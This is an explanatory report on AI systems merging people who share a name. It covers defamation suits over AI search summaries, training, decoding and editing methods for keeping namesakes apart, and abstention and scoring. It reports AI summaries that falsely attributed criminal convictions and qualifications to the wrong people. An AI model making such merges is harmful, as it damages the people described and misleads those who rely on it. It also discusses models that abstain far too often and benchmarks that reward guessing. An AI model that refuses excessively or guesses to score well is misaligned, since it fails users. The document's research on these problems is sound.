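In July 2023 Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft for $25 million. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a Bing search that used ChatGPT had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Bing's summary described the educator and then reported an 18-year prison sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The text linked to a Wikipedia page for Jeffrey Leon Battle, according to the complaint quoted in BCLP's *AI and your business libel risks*.

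The two first names differ only in the order of two letters, and Soundex gives both the code J160. A linkage program would be right to compare the two men, but their careers should have ruled out a match. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* uses the case as an example of true statements that create a false one when combined. In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, so there may never be a public ruling on whether Microsoft was liable.

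The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac shared even less with the man whose criminal record Google's summary attributed to him, since only their surnames matched. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with the summary in December 2025 and cancelled his concert. The Canadian radio station CKOM reports that MacIsaac filed a claim with the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026. He says the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, assault causing bodily harm and luring a child over the internet.

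MacIsaac is asking for $1.5 million, a third of it in punitive damages. The First Nation has apologised publicly. *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (Stoddard, 2026) quotes its apology, which says that an AI-assisted search had "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you". The false summary no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. By the time it was gone, the date of the concert had passed, so the correction could prevent further harm but not undo what readers had already done.

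James Keene's lawsuit against Google seems to involve a shared context rather than a shared name. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatises how he tried to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his latest complaint, from October 2026, alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence without parole, and later as serving it for the murders of three women.

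Those details resemble the other prisoner's part in the case. Any account of the case mentions both men, just as Martin Bernklau's court reports mentioned both him and the defendants. We are inferring that the details came from the other prisoner, and no court has confirmed the complaint's allegations. The complaint also disputes descriptions of Keene as a drug kingpin and gun dealer, but those descriptions may have nothing to do with conflation.

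Keene says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and received a private apology. He alleges that in June 2026 an AI summary still said he was serving a life sentence in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. If that is true, F should include repeated errors as well as the first one. Google argued earlier in the case that its summaries were not statements of fact and came with a warning that AI may make mistakes. In September 2026 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed and treated whether the warning had appeared at all as a disputed question.

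### The German rulings of 2026

A Munich case shows in unusual detail how a summary merged companies. Two related publishers, Verlagshaus24 and GeraMond, sued Google over its answers to searches for the company name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summaries accused both publishers of luring customers into subscription traps. They also accused Verlagshaus24 of charging for services such as business listings on the basis of phone calls that never took place.

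Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), found that the accusation about telephone calls evidently came from a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning, the first source listed for the summary, did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with the suspect firms. The summary also accused the publishers of often changing their names to make themselves harder to identify. In record linkage, a difference in names counts against a match, but this accusation would make the difference look suspicious to a reader rather than like a sign of a false match.

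The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they organised the material in new wording and contained claims that were not in the sources. It also rejected the argument that users could follow the links and check for themselves. It held that Google could have compared the text with the pages it came from, but had not done so even after the publishers complained. The court prohibited most of the statements and rejected the application for two others. Google said it would appeal, as Security Management reports, and the injunction was not final.

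Days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected an application over AI-generated search content about imitation perfumes. That case concerned trademark and competition law and did not involve merged people or companies. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* notes that the Berlin judges saw the summaries as a new way to display other people's content, the opposite of the view in Munich. This disagreement affects where to set the threshold because liability determines whether a search company pays for any of the harm from a false merge or the person described bears all of it.

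A third case involved a flattering error. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot called its two managing directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the clinic responsible, though the judgment was not yet final. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic's website had advertised such qualifications for some current and former employees, but never for the directors. The chatbot may have transferred the qualifications from the employees to the directors, or it may have guessed. Either way, the people at risk were patients choosing a surgeon, so F has to include harm to people who rely on an answer as well as to those it describes.

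### What too much caution costs

If false merges become expensive for the companies that make them, those companies will probably answer less often. The Search Engine Journal column *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* predicts that search systems will stop naming businesses with ambiguous names. The threshold rule supports the logic of this forecast, because raising F moves more cases from merging to abstaining. Being left out of an answer may hurt a small business more than a minor error in it would.

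The burden would fall mainly on people with common names. In the engineers' example, about 60 percent of passages about the right person agree on name, field and city. If the items are independent, the rule with a limit of 0.99 merges all of those passages when the name is rare and none when it is common. Only the engineer with the rare name gets a biography, although both left equally good records. Models already recognise computer scientists with common East Asian names about half as often as those with unique names, although the reasons for the gap are uncertain.

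False splits also harm people. A researcher whose papers are divided between two profiles looks less productive than they are. A parent checking a childminder's record needs to see any real conviction, and a system that withholds every doubtful match will hide some real ones. It is reasonable to set S at 5 for a hobby or a former employer, where a missing fact seems harmless, but not for every fact.

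The cost of abstaining, A, should also be realistic. If A rises from 1 to 4 because users give up when they get no answer, the limits become 0.96 and 0.80. The best choice for the pair at 0.60 then changes from abstaining to separating, so the fact is left out. With these values of F and S, the range for abstaining disappears once A exceeds about 4.8. Giving refusals no cost would make that range far too wide, while counting them as failures would remove a useful option.

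Better evidence helps people with common names more than a lower threshold does. After allowing for clustering, the common-name pair had a match probability of 0.13. A matching birth year raised it to 0.88, still below the 0.99 threshold. Suppose the passages gave full birth dates, and these agreed in 95 percent of true matches and, by chance, in about one in 22,000 other pairs. A matching date would then raise the probability from 0.13 to 0.9997, enough to add a criminal conviction under the stricter threshold of 0.999.

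When no such fact is available, an answer can still say that two similar names belong to different people. Google's later summaries in the Munich case did this, warning readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company mentioned in a similar context. The publisher stayed in the search results, but the other company's record was no longer attributed to it.

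## Training a model to keep people apart

A warning like Google's corrects one answer after someone has complained. Developers could try to prevent merges by changing the training text, the labels on each document, the model's architecture, or what they do after the main training. No published study seems to have trained a model on namesakes in any of these ways and counted how often it merged them. The evidence comes from related tasks, mostly with invented people or general facts.

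### Labelling people in the training text

The most direct change is to work out who each mention refers to and identify that person in the training text. "Reed moved to Aberdeen" would become "The petroleum engineer Daniel Reed moved to Aberdeen". Putting the description first lets the model use it when it processes the name.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) did the labelling half of this job for English Wikipedia, linking about 400 million mentions to Wikidata identifiers. They used hyperlinks, a program that matches names to entities, and another that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. On a page about a quarterback, their system could tell Buffalo the football team from Buffalo the city. But they trained their models on the plain text and kept the identifiers in a separate index, so their work shows that labelling is possible but doesn't show that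 it prevents merges.

Labelling the 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end processors five days. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a common size today, would take 1,000 processors nearly four months. The results would probably be worse too, because hyperlinks were the most useful of the three sources and most websites don't link names to a page about the right person.

Gottesman and colleagues also compared facts their largest model had learned with facts it hadn't. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the learned ones had more often appeared with both entities named explicitly. Learned and unlearned facts that appeared up to ten times did not differ in this way, so the finding, which is only a correlation, offers little help for people who are rarely mentioned. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing pronouns and vague phrases with names, but for people who share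 a name, this would add more ambiguous mentions unless the replacement included a description.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wrote 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifying code. A model with 1.1 billion parameters answered 80.9 percent of questions correctly after training without codes and 88.8 percent when the code followed every sentence. With random numbers as codes, it answered 95.9 percent correctly. Repeating the codes added about 80 percent more tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Placing the code only at the start of a document made answers worse, perhaps because the model came to rely on a code that the questions didn't contain.

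These codes identified documents rather than people. The closest thing to a namesake test compared 352,000 pairs of questions about people who shared a surname but not a first name. The model's ten most likely source documents for one question hardly overlapped with those for the other (0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a shared surname did not lead it to the same documents.

Giving each person a number might therefore work in training. But users don't know the numbers, so the model would still have to learn which description goes with which number. Writing the description into the text avoids that step.

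### Changing how often and in what words people appear

Developers routinely remove duplicate documents from training text, which could reduce how much more often a famous person appears than an obscure namesake. Suppose the singer Daniel Reed appears in 10,000 texts, 40 percent of them copies, and an engineer of the same name appears in 100, 10 percent of them copies. Removing the copies lowers the ratio from 100:1 to about 67:1. If the trend for Llama-2-7B's location questions held, the error rate would fall only from about 74 to 70 percent.

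Larger changes in the ratio have larger effects. In the fine-tuning experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the error rate of GPT-J, an older open model, fell from 76.0 percent at 100:1 to 28.8 percent at 10:1 on the same kind of question. Reaching 10:1 by deletion would mean discarding nine tenths of the texts about the singer. Adding texts about the engineer instead would avoid that loss, but someone would have to write them.

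Repeating the same sentence is a poor way to add training text. In experiments from 2023 on, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. Khalifa and colleagues cite this work to support the point that models struggle to answer questions about a fact unless they have seen it in different forms and positions. Later studies include this variety in their training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), for example, uses five wordings for each fact, such as "was born in", "originates from" and "was brought up in".

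Those experiments tested whether models learn facts, not whether they separate namesakes. Five wordings of "Daniel Reed was born in Dundee" give a model five chances to learn the birthplace but don't indicate that this Daniel Reed is not the singer. For namesakes, each rewritten sentence should also include a detail that is true of only one of the two people. This recommendation is an inference.

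### Attaching the source

Labelling documents takes much less work than labelling people, since most web text comes with a URL. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 across ten benchmarks, the same as a standard model trained on 50 percent more text.

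Replacing each site's name with a random string gave the same score, which suggests that the label helps by grouping documents, regardless of its wording. Both Dick Hanleys have pages on Wikipedia, so the site's name can't separate them, but the full page address could, because Wikipedia gives namesakes different page titles. Gao and colleagues scored 56.8 with full addresses, but their benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure whether the model confused fewer people.

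Broader labels are unlikely to help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only fine-grained labels sped up training. In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) labelled documents by type of source, type of content and how quickly the information goes out of date. With a suitable label in the prompt, their model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 36.6 to 40.4 percent. But the profiles of two engineers on company websites would get the same labels.

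The closest test to telling namesakes apart involves places. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without their web address, country and continent, keeping everything else the same. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", for two countries each, naming the country in the prompt's label. A model succeeded only if changing the country moved its preference towards the right answer in both cases.

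| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Labels helped, but tripling the model's size helped far more, and even the best model failed on three quarters of the pairs. On questions about one country, the labels raised accuracy by 6.7 and 9.2 points. A model can do well on these questions by giving the same answer for both countries, just as a model that always answers about the singer can be right when the question is about the singer.

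Labels can also hurt performance when a prompt is short. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings from artificial grammars, with or without labels for the rules that generated each string. Given the first five symbols and no label, the model trained without labels completed 81 percent of strings correctly. The model trained with full labels completed none, even though half of its training strings had no label. Given 25 symbols, the two models did about equally well.

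A model trained with labels might become worse at working out who a short question like "Where was Daniel Reed born?" is about, even if it has stored the two men separately. Strings of symbols are very different from biographies, so this is a risk to test rather than a prediction.

### Separate entries for people

A developer could give each person a separate representation in the model instead of changing the text. Two projects from 2020 did this for entities in Wikipedia. Entities as Experts, by Févry and colleagues, had a table with one vector for each of about a million entities, and the model looked up an entity's vector when the text mentioned it. LUKE, by Yamada and colleagues, treated entities as extra tokens alongside the words.

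In principle, the two Hanleys could each have had their own vector, but a fixed table of vectors leaves out most little-known people, and the model still has to choose the right entry for each mention. Open chat models such as Llama have no such table, and the idea does not appear to have returned in models that write long answers.

*From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) describes a system that identifies the place a phrase refers to when someone searches for people by location. Each place has its own document and a vector computed from it, so correcting one place's document changes only that place's vector. Correcting a language model's weights for one person, by contrast, risks changing its output about others with the same name.

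### Fine-tuning on contrasting examples

The same search system learns by contrast, from training examples that each pair a name with the right place from a catalogue and a few wrong ones. The wrong ones can include places with the same name. The catalogue identifies each place, so a place is never treated as wrong just because its name is spelled similarly.

A developer could fine-tune a chat model in a similar way, on questions about ambiguous names paired with answers that describe each person separately. Two such examples in the prompt reduced GPT-4's merged answers by more than a third in the AmbigDocs test, but that test gave the model documents to work from. Fine-tuning might teach a model to write about namesakes separately, but it can't provide a distinction the model never learned.

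*When Names Cross Scripts* suggests which examples to include. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged whether pairs of records from historical sources described one person. It made 13 errors when it saw both the names and the historical context, and all 13 were false merges. In ten of those cases, it had correctly kept the people apart when the names were hidden. Training pairs should therefore include people whose names match but whose circumstances don't. They should also include one person under two names, or the model may learn to split people too readily. (Qwen recognised all 54 pairs that did belong together.)

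### Amplifying the word that distinguishes two people

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no training. Zhang and colleagues published a three-step version for overshadowed facts in February 2025.

1. Run the question twice, once as written and once with a word such as "engineer" masked.
2. If the predictions hardly change, conclude that the model is neglecting that word.
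3. Score each plausible next token by log p(token | full question) − log p(token | masked question), and choose the highest score.

The subtraction favours answers that the word makes more likely, even if another answer remains more probable overall. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Birthplace | With "engineer" | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds (the singer's) | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
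| Dundee (the engineer's) | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| Aberdeen (neither man's) | 10% | 1% | 10 |

The correct answer is Dundee, but ordinary decoding gives Leeds and the contrastive method gives Aberdeen. Petroleum engineers are common in Aberdeen, so mentioning the profession makes that answer more likely too. The contrastive method would choose Dundee if only Leeds and Dundee were plausible. Zhang and colleagues exclude only tokens less than 1 percent as probable as the top one, which leaves Aberdeen in. The method could therefore replace an answer that confuses two people with a guess based on profession.

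In their tests, it raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy from 41.4 to 65.0 percent on overshadowed questions about when events happened, and from 20.8 to 46.8 percent on artificial statements. Asking the model to reason step by step left its accuracy on the event questions almost unchanged, at 40.4 percent.

An earlier version of the method reduced Llama-2-7B's error rate from 70.5 to 52.4 percent at an imbalance of 100:1. Zhang and colleagues found that simply repeating the neglected condition in the question lowered errors at 100:1 but raised them at 25:1, from 50.4 to 55.6 percent. None of these tests used namesakes, and the models are old.

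The method addresses misdirected recall because it can only bring out a fact that the weights connect with the distinguishing word. If the two people's facts were merged in storage, adding "engineer" would not make one birthplace more likely than the other.

### Editing one fact

When a model has a single fact wrong, a developer can try to change just that fact. MEMIT, an editing method, treats the vector at the end of a person's name as a key and adjusts the weights so that the key produces a new value.

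*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) examines what happens when many edits share a name. Its test data assigns 100 facts to one John Smith and, for comparison, the same facts to 100 people with different names. In a sentence that starts "John Smith's doctoral advisor is", no words come before the name, so every fact about John Smith has the same key but needs a different value.

The same conflict would arise with two Daniel Reeds. An edit that begins "Daniel Reed's birthplace is" changes what the model does with a key that both men share, so correcting the engineer's birthplace could also change the singer's. "The petroleum engineer Daniel Reed" would produce a different key, though perhaps not different enough. A common check after an edit is to ask for the same kind of fact about someone else. If that person has a different name, the check can't reveal damage to a namesake, so a developer should ask about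 the namesake too. The risk to namesakes is an inference, because the test data has only one John Smith.

Other editing methods store corrections outside the model and search them when a question comes in. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports a test with 50 people called John, each with a different surname, in which the similarity measure that earlier editing methods used gave no clear threshold between a matching entry and a merely similar one. The paper's method therefore uses a different measure and compares only the subject and the relation. No measure can separate people who share a full name on that basis, since "Daniel Reed, birthplace" is identical for both men. A stored correction therefore needs a description as well as a name.

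Putting the correction in the prompt doesn't change the weights or what the model has learned about the namesake, but the model may ignore the correction. Gottesman and colleagues found that such corrections failed most often when the subject and the original answer had frequently appeared together in training. By that pattern, a correction about the engineer would fail most often when it has to override the singer's best-known facts.

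### Labels that are themselves false merges

Labelling the training text requires deciding which mentions refer to the same person, which is record linkage. If the linkage program merges two people, the model learns the error from text in which it is presented as fact.

Even a low error rate can make the less famous person's label unreliable. Suppose a program labels 10,000 texts about the singer and 100 about the engineer, and gets 2 percent of each group wrong. It labels 200 texts about the singer "engineer", along with 98 that are about the engineer, so about two thirds of the texts labeled "engineer" are about the singer. Only 2 of the 9,802 texts labeled "singer" are about the engineer.

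A program that favours famous people makes the opposite mistake. It gives the engineer's label only to texts about him, but it explicitly labels some texts about him as being about the singer. The 2 percent is illustrative, although Hu and colleagues found the same share of errors in their sample of same-label merges.

Errors of this kind may do more damage than random noise because they are consistent with each other, as when a linkage program always confuses the same two men. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this in an invented world of 50 entities, where half of the training statements were false. Models chose the true statement from a pair 57.7 percent of the time when the errors were random, but 46.6 percent when the false statements followed consistent rules. The experiment was tiny, and real labels would contain far fewer errors.

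Linking to an existing database doesn't remove the problem, because its entries may already combine several people. *OK Google, What Is Your Ontology?* (2018) calls such entries chimeras and reports that Freebase, a database that Google used, had a procedure for splitting them. It also mentions Rachel Abrams, who wrote about trying to correct Google's information panel about her. She couldn't see how Google merged or split entries.

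Some precautions would limit the damage:

- **Test the linkage program on namesakes first.** *Namesakes* (2021) provides Wikipedia passages in which people have marked 21,426 mentions as the subject of the page and 7,417 as someone or something else with the same or a similar name.
- **Compare the records with the names hidden as well.** Ten of Qwen's 13 false merges would have shown up as disagreements between the two judgments.
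- **Leave doubtful mentions unlabelled.** These are the possible links of record linkage, and the model can still read them as ordinary text.

Most doubtful mentions will probably be about obscure people with common names. If these mentions are left unlabelled, the people most at risk of being merged would benefit least from the labels.

### An experiment with invented namesakes

Two existing studies come close to a direct test. Pham and colleagues gave 1,000 invented people a second, contradictory biography, and *Formality is Favored* (2024) uses biographies that share a name but differ in every fact. Both studies treat the biographies as conflicting information about one person. The experiment proposed here would treat them as describing two people and measure whether the model can answer correctly about each.

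It would use pairs of invented people and vary three things independently.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Name | Identical; same surname only; unrelated |
| How often the two people appear | 1:1; 10:1; 100:1 |
| Shared context | None; same profession; same profession and city |

With 150 pairs for each of the 27 combinations, the experiment would use 4,050 pairs. One person in each pair would always appear in 20 texts and the other in 20, 200 or 2,000, to separate the effect of rarity from that of a famous namesake. At 100 tokens each, the roughly 3.1 million texts would be less than a tenth the size of Gottesman and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus. The researchers would mix them into ordinary text. A pilot should first confirm that a model can learn about someone with a unique name from 20 texts.

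The two people in a pair never share an employer, birth date, birthplace or university. Half of the texts mention the employer, and the other half are ambiguous without a label. The names must not occur in the ordinary training text. Pham and colleagues took the same precaution.

The researchers would then train otherwise identical models on different versions of the texts:

- plain text;
- text with the employer before each name;
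- text with a number for each person after every sentence;
- text with a source address at the top;
- text with random numbers that identify nobody, to measure the effect of the extra tokens alone;
- text with employer labels, of which 2 or 10 percent are wrong.

Each version needs at least two model sizes, because larger models did better in *MAPLE* but worse in the overshadowing experiments.

Questions would identify each person by employer, as in "Where was Daniel Reed of Norsea Drilling born?" The main outcome is the share of pairs for which the model answers correctly about both people. The conflation rate is the share of answers that give the other person's fact, minus the share expected by coincidence, which is measured on pairs with unrelated names. Each version would have 1,350 pairs with identical names, enough to estimate the main outcome to within about 3 percentage points.

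Some people should also appear under an initial, to test whether labels cause the model to treat one person as two. The researchers could ask about people with unique names to detect any general loss of knowledge. They could also edit one person's birthplace and check whether the namesake's changes too.

Applying contrastive decoding to the plain-text model would help explain the results. If the model then got as many pairs right as the labelled versions, it must have stored the people separately, and the labels would mainly be helping recall. If it still failed on pairs that the labelled versions got right, it more likely stored the two people as one. The clustering method of Sakata and colleagues could check this by showing whether the model's internal vectors for the two people differ.

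Real people's lives are less tidy than invented ones, so a second experiment should use real names. Most of the materials for it already exist. Researchers could retrain Gottesman and colleagues' models on the same Wikipedia text with the identifiers visible, then compare them with the originals on the 500 ambiguous names that Chiang and Lee collected.

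## Declining to answer or asking which person is meant

Training can't separate two people whom the available texts barely distinguish, so a model also needs a way to avoid choosing between them. It can abstain, either by declining to answer or by asking which person the user means. Abstention is the counterpart of the "possible link" in record linkage.

A model may abstain because it can't determine which Daniel Reed a question is about, or because it has no information about the Daniel Reed in question. A clarifying question solves only the first problem. In the second case, the model should respond that it has no information about him.

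### Four responses to an ambiguous name

Suppose a user asks where Daniel Reed was born. The model has learned of two people with that name, a singer born in Leeds and a petroleum engineer born in Dundee.

| Response | Example | When it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't tell which Daniel Reed this is about." | Nobody is available to clarify, or the fact could seriously harm the wrong man |
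| Ask | "Do you mean the singer or the petroleum engineer?" | The user can reply, and a mistake would cost more than a short delay |
| List | "The singer was born in Leeds and the petroleum engineer in Dundee." | There are few candidates, and the answer about each is short |
| Answer for one and name the assumption | "The singer Daniel Reed was born in Leeds." | One candidate is far more likely, and a mistake would do little harm |

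If 99 of every 100 users mean the singer, always asking which person they mean delays 99 of them to prevent one mistake. Including "the singer" in the answer adds only two words and lets the hundredth user notice the mistake. That isn't enough when the answer reports a criminal conviction, because an employer checking on an engineer with the same name may not know that he isn't also a singer.

Listing the two Daniel Reeds works only if the model keeps the facts about each man separate. The list can also look complete when there is a third Daniel Reed whom the model has never encountered.

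A good clarifying question lists the candidates and how they differ. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) studied AI agents that send e-mails and edit files. They recommend that an agent told to e-mail "Alex" ask whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. Asking only "Which Alex?" leaves the user to work out what the agent needs. For a low-risk task such as finding a document, they suggest that showing several candidates may be enough.

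Whether a system asks or refuses can depend on whether a user is there to reply. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that turns a public expert's writings into instructions for AI agents. Before collecting anything, the tool runs a web search and has a model judge whether several notable people share the expert's name. If they do, the user picks one. In an automated run, the tool instead stops and prints the setting that would identify the right person.

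Some questions about a shared name need no clarification. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia, while "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. By this definition, the birthplace question about Daniel Reed is ambiguous, but a question about his native language isn't if both men grew up speaking English.

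Their program generates ten candidate answers, checks each pair for contradictions and classifies the question from the pattern. It depends on having the conflicting answers in the first place. A model that knows only the singer would produce only Leeds, or ways of saying Leeds, and would see no reason to ask. (Lee, Park and colleagues reduce this problem by supplying a relevant document, where one exists.)

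### Medieval names with and without evidence

The most detailed experiment on abstention and shared names is MHER, the benchmark of people from the Mongol world in *When Names Cross Scripts*. Each question is whether two mentions of a name in historical sources refer to the same person. The names come from several languages and scripts, so a person's name can look quite different from one source to another, and different people can have names that look identical.

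For each pair, a model gives probabilities for "same", "different" and "ambiguous", and the most probable option counts as its decision. An "ambiguous" decision is an abstention, which ordinary accuracy counts as incorrect because every pair in the main test has a known answer.

The first test gave five models 316 pairs of names, half of them matching, with no information beyond the language and script.

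| Model | Abstained | Answered | Correct answers | Accuracy on all 316 | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.89% | 13 | 13 | 4.11% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.99% | 19 | 19 | 6.01% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.23% | 53 | 53 | 16.77% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.61% | 115 | 111 | 35.13% | 96.52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 316 | 212 | 67.09% | 67.09% |

Qwen had the highest overall accuracy and by far the most errors. It scored only slightly higher than the 64.87 percent of a program that compared the names by a general measure of similarity. Sol made no errors, but it was probably too cautious, since Terra answered about nine times as many questions and was nearly always right.

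The second test used 108 of the same pairs and added a short paraphrase of source material about each person, with details such as dates, relatives, offices and places. The paraphrases never stated that two names belonged to one person, and they left out the person's other names. For matching pairs, the evidence on each side had to come from an independent source. The table shows accuracy on these 108 pairs, including accuracy on a version that gave the evidence but hid the names.

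| Model | Names only | Evidence only | Names and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.63% | 92.59% | 99.07% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.48% | 80.56% | 99.07% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.37% | 94.44% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.41% | 87.04% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.00% | 94.44% | 87.96% |

When given evidence, Sol correctly answered 102 of the questions it had abstained on and abstained again on one. Possible links in record linkage should work the same way, with a pair set aside while the evidence is weak and decided once better evidence arrives.

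Qwen was less accurate with names and evidence than with evidence alone. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but all 13 errors were false merges, and ten occurred only when the names were included. In five of those ten, Qwen claimed without support that one name was an alias or transliteration of the other. In four, its explanation mentioned conflicting details, such as different dates or roles, but it still answered "same". In the tenth, it confused two people with broadly similar roles or periods.

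The 108 pairs include the five pairs of different people with identical names. From the names alone, the models made 25 decisions about these five pairs. None was correct, but most were abstentions. Sol, Luna and Gemini never gave a wrong answer in the names-only test, so they abstained on all 15 of theirs. Terra gave only three wrong answers on the 108 pairs, so it abstained on at least two of its five. Qwen never abstained, so it falsely merged all five. In total, there were 17 to 20 abstentions and five to eight false merges. Abstaining is the best response to two identical names with no other evidence, although the benchmark scores it as incorrect.

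When given evidence, the models made 24 of the 25 decisions correctly, and Sol abstained on the other. This is strong evidence that the models could separate these particular people, but the decisions cover only five pairs, so they are not 25 independent cases. The test also includes only pairs for which the benchmark's compilers could assemble enough evidence for both mentions. Records in real archives can be damaged, contradictory or missing, so models would presumably have to abstain more often there.

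MHER also includes ten pairs on which historians have not reached a secure conclusion. The instructions told the models this and said they didn't have to decide. All five models, including Qwen, abstained on all ten. Qwen can therefore abstain when told that a case is unresolved, but it never did so on the 316 pairs without that hint.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

For a model that sometimes abstains, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Terra answered 115 of 316 questions, for a coverage of 36.4 percent, and 111 of those 115 answers were correct, for a selective accuracy of 96.5 percent.

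Neither number is informative alone. A model could reach perfect selective accuracy by answering one easy question. Low coverage also leaves few answers for estimating the error rate. Sol answered 13 questions, all correctly, but its true error rate when it answers could still be as high as 23 percent.

If a model gives a confidence for each answer, a developer can choose how often it abstains by setting a minimum confidence. A risk–coverage curve shows the result of every possible minimum by plotting risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

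Suppose a model answers ten questions about people, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The answers at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 are wrong.

| Minimum confidence | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| None | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

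Ideally, a model's wrong answers are its least confident ones, so risk stays at zero until coverage is high. Here, the wrong answer at 0.90 creates an early peak in risk. The model may have answered a question about the engineer with a well-known fact about the singer. Raising the minimum confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 would remove that error and three correct answers.

### How scoring rewards guessing

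Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under this rule a guess can gain a point but never lose one, so abstaining is never the best choice. They argue that optimising models for these tests encourages guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. A model that asks which Daniel Reed is meant would also score zero under such a rule.

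Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) As with record linkage thresholds that weigh the harm of errors, the model should be more certain before it answers when an error would be more harmful.

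The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking of models. The next table applies several penalties to the 316 names-only decisions in MHER.

| Model | No penalty | 1 point (t = 0.5) | 3 points (t = 0.75) | 9 points (t = 0.9) | 99 points (t = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
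| GPT-5.6 Terra | 111 | 107 | 99 | 75 | −285 |
| Qwen3-8B | 212 | 108 | −100 | −724 | −10,084 |

Qwen wins easily without a penalty but leads Terra by only one point at a penalty of 1. Terra wins at 3 and 9, and Gemini wins at 99. Gemini's lead there is fragile, because one error among its 53 answers would have left it with −47 points. The prompts didn't mention these penalties, and doing so might have changed how often the models abstained.

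Developers can build a similar rule into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Such a reward depends on accurate marking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact matching can reject a valid answer if its form is missing from the list of accepted answers. People's names have many valid forms, so careless marking could teach a model to abstain about people it knows.

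### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also connect errors to facts that appear only once in training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after its main training.

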